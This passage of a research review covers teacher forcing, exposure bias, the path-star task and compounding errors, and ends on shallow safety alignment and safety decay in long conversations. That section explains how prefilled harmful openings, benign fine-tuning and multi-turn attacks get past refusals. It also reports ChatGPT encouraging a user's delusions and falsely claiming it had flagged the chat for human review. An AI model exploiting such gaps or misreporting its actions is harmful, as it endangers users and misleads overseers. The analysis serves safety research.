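| Attention dropout | 58.6 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
| Random tokens | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 | 30.4 |

Random tokens doubled the average, but the gap in points grew because the first sentence gained 19 points and the last group only 11. The swap experiment is clearer because it holds content constant. With random tokens, Llama-2 70B lost less than 2% in that experiment when the first sentence moved to later places.

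Shuffling puts each sentence in each position about equally often, so position can't explain the remaining gap between 51.6% and 14.7%. This again suggests that content is the cause. Accuracy on the original first sentences also rose, even though shuffling usually moved them further back, so a varied prefix seems to matter more than a short one.

Training for longer was a less reliable remedy. Doubling the number of steps helped Llama-2 7B mainly with facts near the beginning, although Zephyr 7B, a model derived from Mistral, also improved on later facts. Adding four ChatGPT paraphrases of each article raised Llama-2 7B's average to 21.9%, or to 37.8% when combined with random tokens. The paraphrases rarely changed the order of the sentences much, and they helped least with facts near the end.

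Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, also replaced input tokens at random, and raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy on questions about four sets of documents from 17.6% to 27.7%. They attribute the gain to less overfitting to exact prefixes but did not measure accuracy by token position. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, found that blending the true tokens with the model's own predictions can help with mathematics problems too. A gain from altering inputs therefore does not by itself show that the training corrects a position bias.

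A model that has memorised a document can also supply the missing prefix by reciting the text up to the relevant sentence. *Beyond Memorization* (2024) reports that models could reproduce memorised text in order but struggled to access passages in its middle. Their answers improved when they recited the text first.

Saito and colleagues only fine-tuned existing models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) provides related evidence from pretraining, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and books repeated at controlled frequencies. The models recalled text word for word most often when prompted with a short passage from the start of a training window, and much less often when the passage began slightly later. This agrees with Izzo's finding that repeated training on the same few windows ties predictions to the start of the window. However, continuing a passage is a different task from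 answering a question about it.

### The words just before the answer

The wording of a question can also prevent recall, even if no sentences preceded the fact in training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught invented capitals to small models in two stages. In the first stage, one model saw a set of facts only as statements, while another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both then trained on 1,000 new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y."

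The two models completed 99.5% and 99.7% of the new facts correctly when given "The capital of X is". When given "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both stages, the model trained only on statements scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%. The statement-only model had still stored the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the statement form produces, its accuracy rose to 96.3%.

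Across sixteen forms of request, accuracy rose from 2% when the request shared one final word with the training statement to 97% when it shared four. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the request did not change which forms worked. For these facts, recall depended mainly on the last few words of the prefix.

Saito and colleagues trained their models on questions in the same format, and the models still did worse on later facts, so unfamiliar wording alone can't explain their results. In both studies, though, the prefix changes between training and use. The answer "Lisbon" stays correct, so this is a covariate shift, and it can occur even if no position is new or rare. A fact's place in the document matters because it determines how much preceding text the model can learn to rely on.

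### The path-star task

Teacher forcing can also make some tokens much easier to predict than others. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a task in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central node. The model receives the central node, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path to the goal.

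Suppose node 5 is the centre, one path runs 5 → 12 → 8 → 3, and the other runs 5 → 20 → 14 → 9. If the goal is 9, the answer is 5, 20, 14, 9. During training, the model predicts each node in the answer given the correct earlier nodes.

| Node to predict | Answer revealed so far | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | Trace the path back from 9 to 14 to 20 |
| 14 | 5, 20 | Look up the connection that starts at 20 |
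| 9 | 5, 20, 14 | Look up the connection that starts at 14 |

Only the first choice depends on the goal, because two connections start at 5. Every later node can be found by a simple lookup from the one before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

With d paths, a model that has learned only the lookup has a loss of ln d on the first choice and zero on the rest. In the example, the loss is 0.69 on the first choice and averages 0.23 over the three tokens. Once the lookup is perfect, only the first choice still provides a training signal.

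That signal is weak because the model gets the first node right only if it performs every backward step correctly. If there were 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would work. A partly correct combination would do no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that under assumptions of this kind, learning from the first token alone takes time exponential in the number of steps.

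Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 graphs. All the models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs their accuracy was about 1/d, the same as picking one of the d paths at random. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it was the wrong one, so they had learned to look up each next node but not to choose a path.

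Two changes to the training tested the explanation. The first reversed the answer, so that the model started at the goal and every step was a lookup. Models then learned the task, even when trained from scratch. The second replaced the revealed answer with identical dummy tokens, which made the lookup impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and succeeded on new examples.

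The training and test graphs had the same size and came from the same distribution. The text before the first choice is also of the same kind in both, since the model has not yet written anything that could contain a mistake. A distribution shift between training and use therefore doesn't explain this failure. The difficulty of the prediction changes with position, and the hardest token gets too little training signal.

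### Breaking the task into subtasks

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the lookup is not the sole cause. Small transformers performed no better than chance even when every training graph was new, so memorisation of a fixed set of graphs cannot explain the failure. But several small changes to the task made it learnable.

One change was to name any node on the correct path as the goal during training, while still requiring the whole path as the answer. In the example, the model has to trace back two steps if the goal is 9, one step if it is 14 and none if it is 20. The easier cases teach parts of the procedure that the harder ones need. Models could still find the later nodes by lookup, but they learned to choose the right path on small graphs.

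Hiding some of the revealed answer has a similar effect. If 20 is missing from the prefix, the model can find 14 by tracing back one step from 9, which is part of the work needed for the first choice. Training on graphs of different sizes also made the task learnable, as did a loss that ranks all the remaining path nodes in order. Frydenlund argues that each method works by breaking the task into subtasks.

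Another experiment suggests that the main difficulty is tracing a path through several connections without writing out the steps, rather than choosing between paths. Frydenlund had models first write down the two end nodes of every path, in a fixed order. They could produce the first node of a pair, but usually failed to find the node at the other end of the same path, although this involves no choice. The models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

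The causal mask adds to this difficulty because a connection in the shuffled list may come before or after the one it joins, and the model has to learn a separate rule for each case. When Frydenlund kept each path's connections in order, though still mixed with those of other paths, models learned the task on small graphs without any other change.

None of his methods kept working as the graphs grew. He also leaves open why breaking up the task is necessary. But the results do show that a model can learn the task even with teacher forcing and the lookup still available.

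### Later work on the path-star task

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

They then used trees that branch at every step, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Ordinary training began to work, as expected if the lookup had been an obstacle. Predicting extra tokens still did better in most settings, so its benefit can't come only from preventing the lookup. In a simplified two-layer transformer, Huang and colleagues prove that the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, after which the second layer can find the node before the goal.

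Models trained in other ways also solve the task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for models that can fill in the answer in any order, although the models failed to learn in some runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% on every graph shape it tested, with a different training objective.

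Models can avoid this failure if they memorise one graph instead of reading a new one in each prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise the connections of one large graph. With ordinary next-token training, the models found paths to goals whose full paths had not been in the training data, even in very large graphs. The learned vectors for the nodes reflected how far apart the nodes were in the graph, so the model could choose the first node more easily than by tracing every step.

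In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the lookup by training models to output only the first node after the centre. A small transformer learned to search three steps ahead but failed at four. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in its prompt and no written reasoning. The lookup was absent throughout, so these limits must have another cause. Removing the later nodes also removed any training signal they might have provided for the subtasks.

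Models that had learned to search five steps ahead could solve some problems with up to eight steps, although training directly on six to eight steps had failed. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward path before answering, the models could solve 20-step graphs after 20 training updates.

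## Errors in the model's own earlier output

When a language model writes an answer, it continues from its own text. If the prompt has 500 tokens, the model's own output makes up about a sixth of the prefix at the 100th token of the answer and nine tenths at the 4,500th. Teacher forcing never trains the model on such prefixes, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. The mismatch grows as the output gets longer, even when every position and distance between tokens is common in the training data.

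A wrong token early in a recurrent model's output can take the model to a state it never reached in training, where it is more likely to choose another wrong token (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*).

### The bound from imitation learning

The same problem had come up earlier in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car. The demonstrations only cover places where the expert drove, so once the program drifts elsewhere, it has no examples to follow.

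Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the expert reached, and the task has T steps that each cost at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound that they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J(π) is the program's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. The square arises because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to errors on up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a program that always recovered from its mistakes would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 10.

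Some tasks come close to this limit. Suppose a model reads a string of bits and reports after each one whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, working from its previous answer. Each update is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong answer stays wrong until a second faulty update cancels the first. The answer at step t is therefore wrong with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t}{2}$$

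Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, this adds up to 4.7 wrong answers, compared with 0.1 if the model received the true previous answer each time. This is why Ross and Bagnell's bound is tight. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example with the same formula.

In this example, the model's updates are as reliable after a wrong answer as after a right one, so all the harm comes from carrying a wrong value forward. An unfamiliar prefix can do further harm by making the next update less reliable. The bound covers both effects, but only the second is a failure to generalise.

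### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, turned the bound into a measurement. They define the error at one step as the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the next token and the model's. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the average error over the first l tokens when the prefixes are real text. Let $R_l$, the accumulated regret, be the sum of the same errors when the model has written the prefixes itself. The excess accumulated error is

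$$\frac{R_l - l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l} \times 100\%$$

If the error on real prefixes averages 0.05 per token over 100 tokens, ordinary prediction error accounts for a regret of 5. If the measured regret is 8, the additional 3 comes from the prefixes the model wrote itself, which is an excess of 60% over ordinary prediction error.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so Arora and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in. They gave the small GPT-2 model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it continue to at most 512 tokens. The excess error was 61% when the model always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding) and 39% when it sampled from its own distribution. Perplexity correlated only weakly with regret per token (0.40) because it only measures errors on real prefixes.

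Accumulated error has been described as growing nearly quadratically, but it was far below the worst-case bound, which would allow an excess of about 50,000% over 500 tokens. If the excess rises in proportion to length and reaches 70%, the quadratic part is less than half of the total error.

The size of the excess is also uncertain. The stand-in model was itself trained with teacher forcing, so its probabilities may be unreliable after GPT-2's more repetitive output. Greedy decoding would produce unusual text even from a model with perfect probabilities. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by He and colleagues, which found that language models can recover by themselves after a bad prefix.

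### Drift in a simulated market

A model of financial data gives a cleaner measurement, because real continuations are plentiful and no stand-in model is needed. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent model with 78.5 million parameters that predicts the stream of orders for Google's stock. The model read 500 real messages, each 26 tokens long, and generated the next 500. The researchers compared the distributions of generated and real tokens at each position across 4,096 continuations.

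The divergence between model-generated and real data grew by a factor of 3.1 from the first 25 messages to the last 25. The divergence between two sets of real data, measured the same way, stayed flat, so the growth doesn't come from the estimation method or from later messages being harder to compare.

The result may still combine two kinds of harm, accumulated error and worse prediction after the model's own output. A small bias in the predicted prices could add up over 500 messages even if the model predicted equally well after its own output. Comparing the model's errors at the same late positions after real messages and after its own would separate the two.

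### Compounding over 100 steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, it completes t steps without error with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy, 100 steps succeed in

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$$

or about 37% of runs. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to one half is ln 0.5 / ln p. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

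Now suppose that each error in the history also lowers the accuracy of later steps by two percentage points. The expected number of errors $E_t$ after t steps then follows

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + 0.01 + 0.02\,E_t$$

After 100 steps, the average run contains 3.1 errors instead of 1, and average accuracy at the 100th step is 92.9% instead of 99%.

The share of error-free runs is still 37%, because the extra errors only begin after the first one. The effect therefore doesn't change a success rate that counts only perfect runs. Detecting it requires measuring accuracy at individual steps after histories with different numbers of errors.

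### A running sum with errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made that measurement in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running sum. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous sum correctly, even if that sum was already wrong.

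In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters looked up numbers and kept a running sum over many turns, without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give roughly that result, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The models made almost no errors when looking up numbers and adding them were separate tasks, so the difficulty lay in combining the two while keeping track of the sum.

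To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length in every condition, so differences in accuracy between conditions come from the errors.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at that turn fell further with each increase in the share of errors in the history. In this second effect, called self-conditioning, a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

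Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy declined as the share of errors in those earlier answers rose.

Self-conditioning persists in larger models, which counts against the idea that erroneous histories are simply unfamiliar, since larger models usually cope better with unfamiliar text. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In ordinary text, a list of sums with several mistakes probably has more further down, so a good predictor of the next token should expect more mistakes. On this account, the model generalises correctly from its training data, and the mismatch is partly one of task, because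 the user wants a correct sum instead of a likely continuation.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to check their earlier sums gave mixed results. Checking used up the context window faster and sometimes led to new mistakes. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey, likewise reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

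Similar failures seem to occur in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because identifying the mistaken step in such tasks often requires judgement.

### Experiments from 2026

Most of the detailed evidence still comes from small or older models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a 400-step ledger task without written reasoning. At each step the model had to count the records so far, process the current one and recognise any record it had already seen.

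The counter made no errors in 20 runs (8,000 steps), but in the same runs the rate of errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of the rise came from the model failing to recognise records last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and some from it wrongly reporting new records as duplicates.

Serval then raised one counter value in the history by 10. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong value and was still off by 10 some 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. The model kept adding 1 correctly, so almost none of the later steps were mistakes under the running-sum task's scoring rule. The experiment shows how long a wrong value can persist, but not self-conditioning.

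A failed action can also make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript, the models repeated the exact call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the increase came from the call's presence in the text, regardless of the message that followed. This supports the explanation that models continue patterns in the text.

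*DeLoop* (2026) found that agents failed in 59.5% of runs where they repeated an action and got the same result, compared with 33.4% of other runs. Hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure, so the difference may overstate the harm done by repetition itself.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models that continued either from their own earlier replies or from the real ones. Averaged over all prompts, using the real history did not significantly improve how closely the replies matched the reference text (p = 0.36). With one overly detailed prompt, however, models continuing from their own replies soon began to answer with bare acknowledgements. Each acknowledgement made the next more likely, and quality collapsed within ten turns. With the same prompt and the real history, quality stayed level for all 36 turns. Exposure bias may therefore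 matter little until a model makes a mistake that it tends to repeat.

### Few decisive tokens

The $p^t$ calculation treats every token as equally important. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy to predict from nearby words and that only a few decide whether an answer is right. If k of n tokens are decisive, they estimate the chance of a correct output as

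$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for decisive and other tokens. With a uniform error rate of 1%, only 0.004% of 1,000-token outputs would be correct. If only 90 of the tokens are decisive and the others are never wrong, the figure is 40%.

A 1% error rate per token is therefore a poor guide to long texts, but the chance of a correct output can still fall exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements in which about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If these are the decisive tokens and their share stays constant, an output of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them. With a 1% error rate at each, the chance that the whole output is correct is about 0.01%. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume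 that it does, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

The experiments support one part of the objection, that error rates differ. Serval's counter and duplicate checks had very different error rates within the same outputs. In the path-star task, the models fail at the first node and then follow the chosen path almost perfectly. But one wrong decisive token can spoil everything after it. In the running-sum task, every turn is decisive, so the number of decisive steps grows in proportion to the task's length. Accuracy at each step also falls.

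Arbuzov and colleagues also note that sampling several answers and taking the most common one often corrects errors, because different samples make mistakes in different places. This helped only slightly on the running sum. The number of decisive steps therefore seems to depend on the task, and long calculations or agent tasks may have many more of them per page than an essay does.

### Training on the model's own output

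If unfamiliar prefixes cause the extra errors, training should include prefixes that the model itself produces. Scheduled sampling, an early attempt at this, randomly gives the model either the true previous token or its own prediction at each step, and uses more predictions as training goes on. In a test on image captioning, it raised the score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. With random tokens instead of the model's predictions, the score still rose to 29.2, so only part of the gain came from training on the model's own mistakes.

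Scheduled sampling is flawed because the target stays the same when the prefix changes. If the true caption begins "a brown dog" and the model predicts "dog" instead of "brown", the next target is still "dog", which teaches the model to write "a dog dog". Always using the model's own predictions lowered the score to 11.2. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a model that can't yet do the task, but poorly matched targets may have contributed.

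In DAgger, the imitation-learning method that Ross and colleagues proposed, the program acts, the expert supplies the target by stating what it would have done in each situation the program reached, and the program trains on all the examples collected so far. This repeats for several rounds. Under certain conditions, the extra loss is then at most about $u\,T\,\varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error on the situations collected in training and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

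Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, ran an unusually clear test of this idea. Their model answers a question by collecting passages one at a time rather than generating text, and each search depends on the passages it has already found. Ordinary training uses only correct earlier passages. In on-policy training, half of the examples come from the model's own searches, and the target is the first correct passage still missing. The table shows how often, in percent, each model found a missing passage next when both started from the same earlier passages.

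| Earlier passages | Teacher forcing | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| One wrong | 25.0 | 35.8 |
| Two or more wrong | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| At least one wrong | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| The same, with the wrong ones deleted | 32.1 | 35.3 |

The last two rows separate the harm done by the mistakes from the difficulty of the questions where they occur. Wrong passages lowered the first model's score by 11.3 points and the second's by only 2.2. On-policy training hardly changed the results when all earlier passages were correct, so it did not just produce a better model.

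Training on artificial errors raised the share of questions for which the model found every passage within its first five results from 44.6% to 47.9%. Training on the model's own errors raised it to 50.5%, so about half of the benefit came from exposure to mistakes of any kind. A fixed set of the model's own errors gave 48.4%, so it helped to collect new ones as the model changed. Each figure comes from a single training run.

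For language models, on-policy distillation replaces the expert with a larger model. The smaller model writes a text, and the larger one supplies the probabilities for each next token. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods for training a small GPT-2 model. The average score for overlap with reference answers was 17.2 with ordinary distillation on fixed texts, and between 17.5 and 21.3 with three on-policy methods. Their own method, which uses fixed texts but also matches the two models' intermediate layers, scored 21.1 and reduced exposure bias compared with ordinary distillation. Training on self-written text is therefore not the only way to reduce exposure bias, and the on-policy methods differ in other ways that could explain their gains.

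Reinforcement learning and related methods also train on the model's own output, but they score whole outputs instead of supplying a target for each token. In the market simulation, a second network learned to distinguish generated from real continuations, and its scores guided small changes to the model. The divergence then grew 2.3-fold over 500 messages instead of 3.1-fold, and the excess that built up after the first 25 messages was 26% smaller. Further pretraining on real data with the same amount of computation made no significant difference.

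Slower growth can be misleading, however. When Bismuth and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, its divergence grew even more slowly but started 75% higher than the original model's. By the end of the rollout, the two models' divergences were almost equal.

For text-generating agents, *DeLoop* paired actions from the model's own runs, matching one that repeated an earlier step with one that made progress. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions that made progress reduced the share of runs with repetition from 57.3% to 6.1%.

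Reinforcement learning may also explain why the reasoning models in the running-sum task were unaffected by their earlier errors, since it rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. But those models also worked out each answer from scratch, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Testing models before and after reinforcement learning, with the same reasoning format and history, would show how much the training contributes.

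## Safety training and long conversations

Post-training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people in distress. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, note that most of this training uses single harmful prompts and feedback on isolated responses. The learned behaviour might not carry over to tokens far into a response, or to responses far into a conversation. These are different problems because each response starts from its first token, however late it comes in the conversation.

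### The first tokens of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how much the predictions of the two versions differed at each token of the answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

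Here x is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token k. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, which means that safety training had changed the model's predictions very little once a harmful answer had begun.

Starting an answer with a refusal phrase is enough to make even a model without safety training mostly safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore succeed just by making such openings more likely. The safety-trained version began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

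The probability of a harmful answer h is a product of two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the product is zero, even if the model would be certain to continue with the rest after that token. Ordinary post-training rarely corrects the second probability. People don't write demonstrations that begin with harmful advice and then refuse. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own output, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful openings, so it gets little training on how to continue from them.

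The late tokens are unfamiliar because of the text before them, though their positions in the sequence may be ordinary. Anything that gets a response past its usual opening can expose this gap in safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also expose it. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%.

### Training the model to recover

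To train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The refusal came at the very start with 50% probability, and otherwise after 1 to 100 harmful tokens, with every number equally likely. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with its original answers.

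Further training on this mixture made Llama-2-7B-Chat diverge more from the base model at later tokens. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model went on to give a harmful answer when its response already contained the start of one.

| Harmful tokens already in the response | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
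| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

After recovery training, the model's win rate against a reference model on general usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The architecture did not change, so it can't have prevented recovery at later tokens. But the comparison is with the original model, so some of the gain may come from additional safety training in general. Recovery training also didn't remove every weakness, as one kind of attack that acts through the request still produced harmful answers 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

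Another experiment protected the opening during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues multiplied the gradient at token t by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes a token more likely than it was. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely, its weight falls to 0.02 with β = 2 but only to 0.89 with β = 0.1. With this constraint, training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to just 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The opening tokens therefore carried most of the safety behaviour that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged.

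*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly three models suppressed unsafe answers. Between response positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the new order. Total suppression over the response also roughly tripled, so the new order seems to have strengthened the effect everywhere without shifting much of it to later tokens.

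A model may also detect harm at late positions without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless responses become easier to tell apart from a model's internal state as the response gets longer. The difference is clear at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the words of the response itself. If this is right, late positions mainly lack the connection between detecting harm and refusing.

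### Shallow training or important first choices

Changes concentrated in early tokens aren't in themselves a defect. Let $V_0$ be the probability that the base model answers a request safely, and $V(s)$ the same probability once the answer has begun with the opening $s$. The smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes every answer safe keeps only the base model's safe answers and scales up their probabilities. This multiplies the probability of the opening by $V(s)/V_0$ and that of a safe continuation by $1/V(s)$.

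If we treat the averages for Llama-2-7B as values for a single request, $V_0$ is 0.314 and V(s) is 0.979 for "I apologize, but I cannot". Ideal training would then make this opening 3.1 times as likely. It would change little after that, making the rest of the answer only 1.02 times as likely, because answers that begin this way are already almost always safe.

This argument applies only to answers that the trained model would write. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers. A model that could recover partway through such an answer would have to change course, so its later predictions would differ a lot from the base model's. The low divergence they found is therefore evidence of shallow training.

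*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measures how much reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks changes a model's predictions at each token. The team took answers that the trained models had written to competition mathematics problems, and compared those models' predictions with the base model's at each position. There was almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions with one training method, and at more than 98% with a more restrictive method.

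Average divergence was highest near the start of the answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The team links the early changes to choosing an approach and the late ones to formatting and ending the answer. Individual answers varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed demonstrations, raised divergence across the whole answer, though divergence also peaked near the start.

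The few tokens that training changes have a large effect on accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices raised accuracy towards the trained model's level, and a similarly small number of swaps in the other direction erased the gains. This supports the view that training concentrates on important choices, like the single choice that decides the answer in the path-star task. But the swaps targeted disagreements between the models at any position, so they don't show that early tokens matter most.

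The team tracked answers that the trained models wrote themselves, so their curve can't show whether the training was shallow. Testing this would require giving the models a flawed start to a solution and measuring whether they recover.

### Reports from long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may refer a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement includes no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content.

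The best-documented case is Allan Brooks's 2025 conversation with ChatGPT, which was over a million words long. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do.

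Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so automated tools could detect at least some of the problem while the model continued. But a single case can't show how much the conversation's length contributed, because the subject, the user's beliefs and the model's earlier encouragement may also have contributed.

Very long conversations may be rare even among people who come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages from 19 users in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, so the shorter half of the conversations contained at most about 9% of the messages.

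According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced further changes for cases where risk emerges over time. The company also paused internal access to a model built for very long autonomous tasks after observing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

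### Experiments on conversation length

The steepest decline comes from a test by Salmani and Lewis, in which three open models responded to a simulated user who kept pursuing one of two harmful aims. A second copy of the model being tested played the user. A classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

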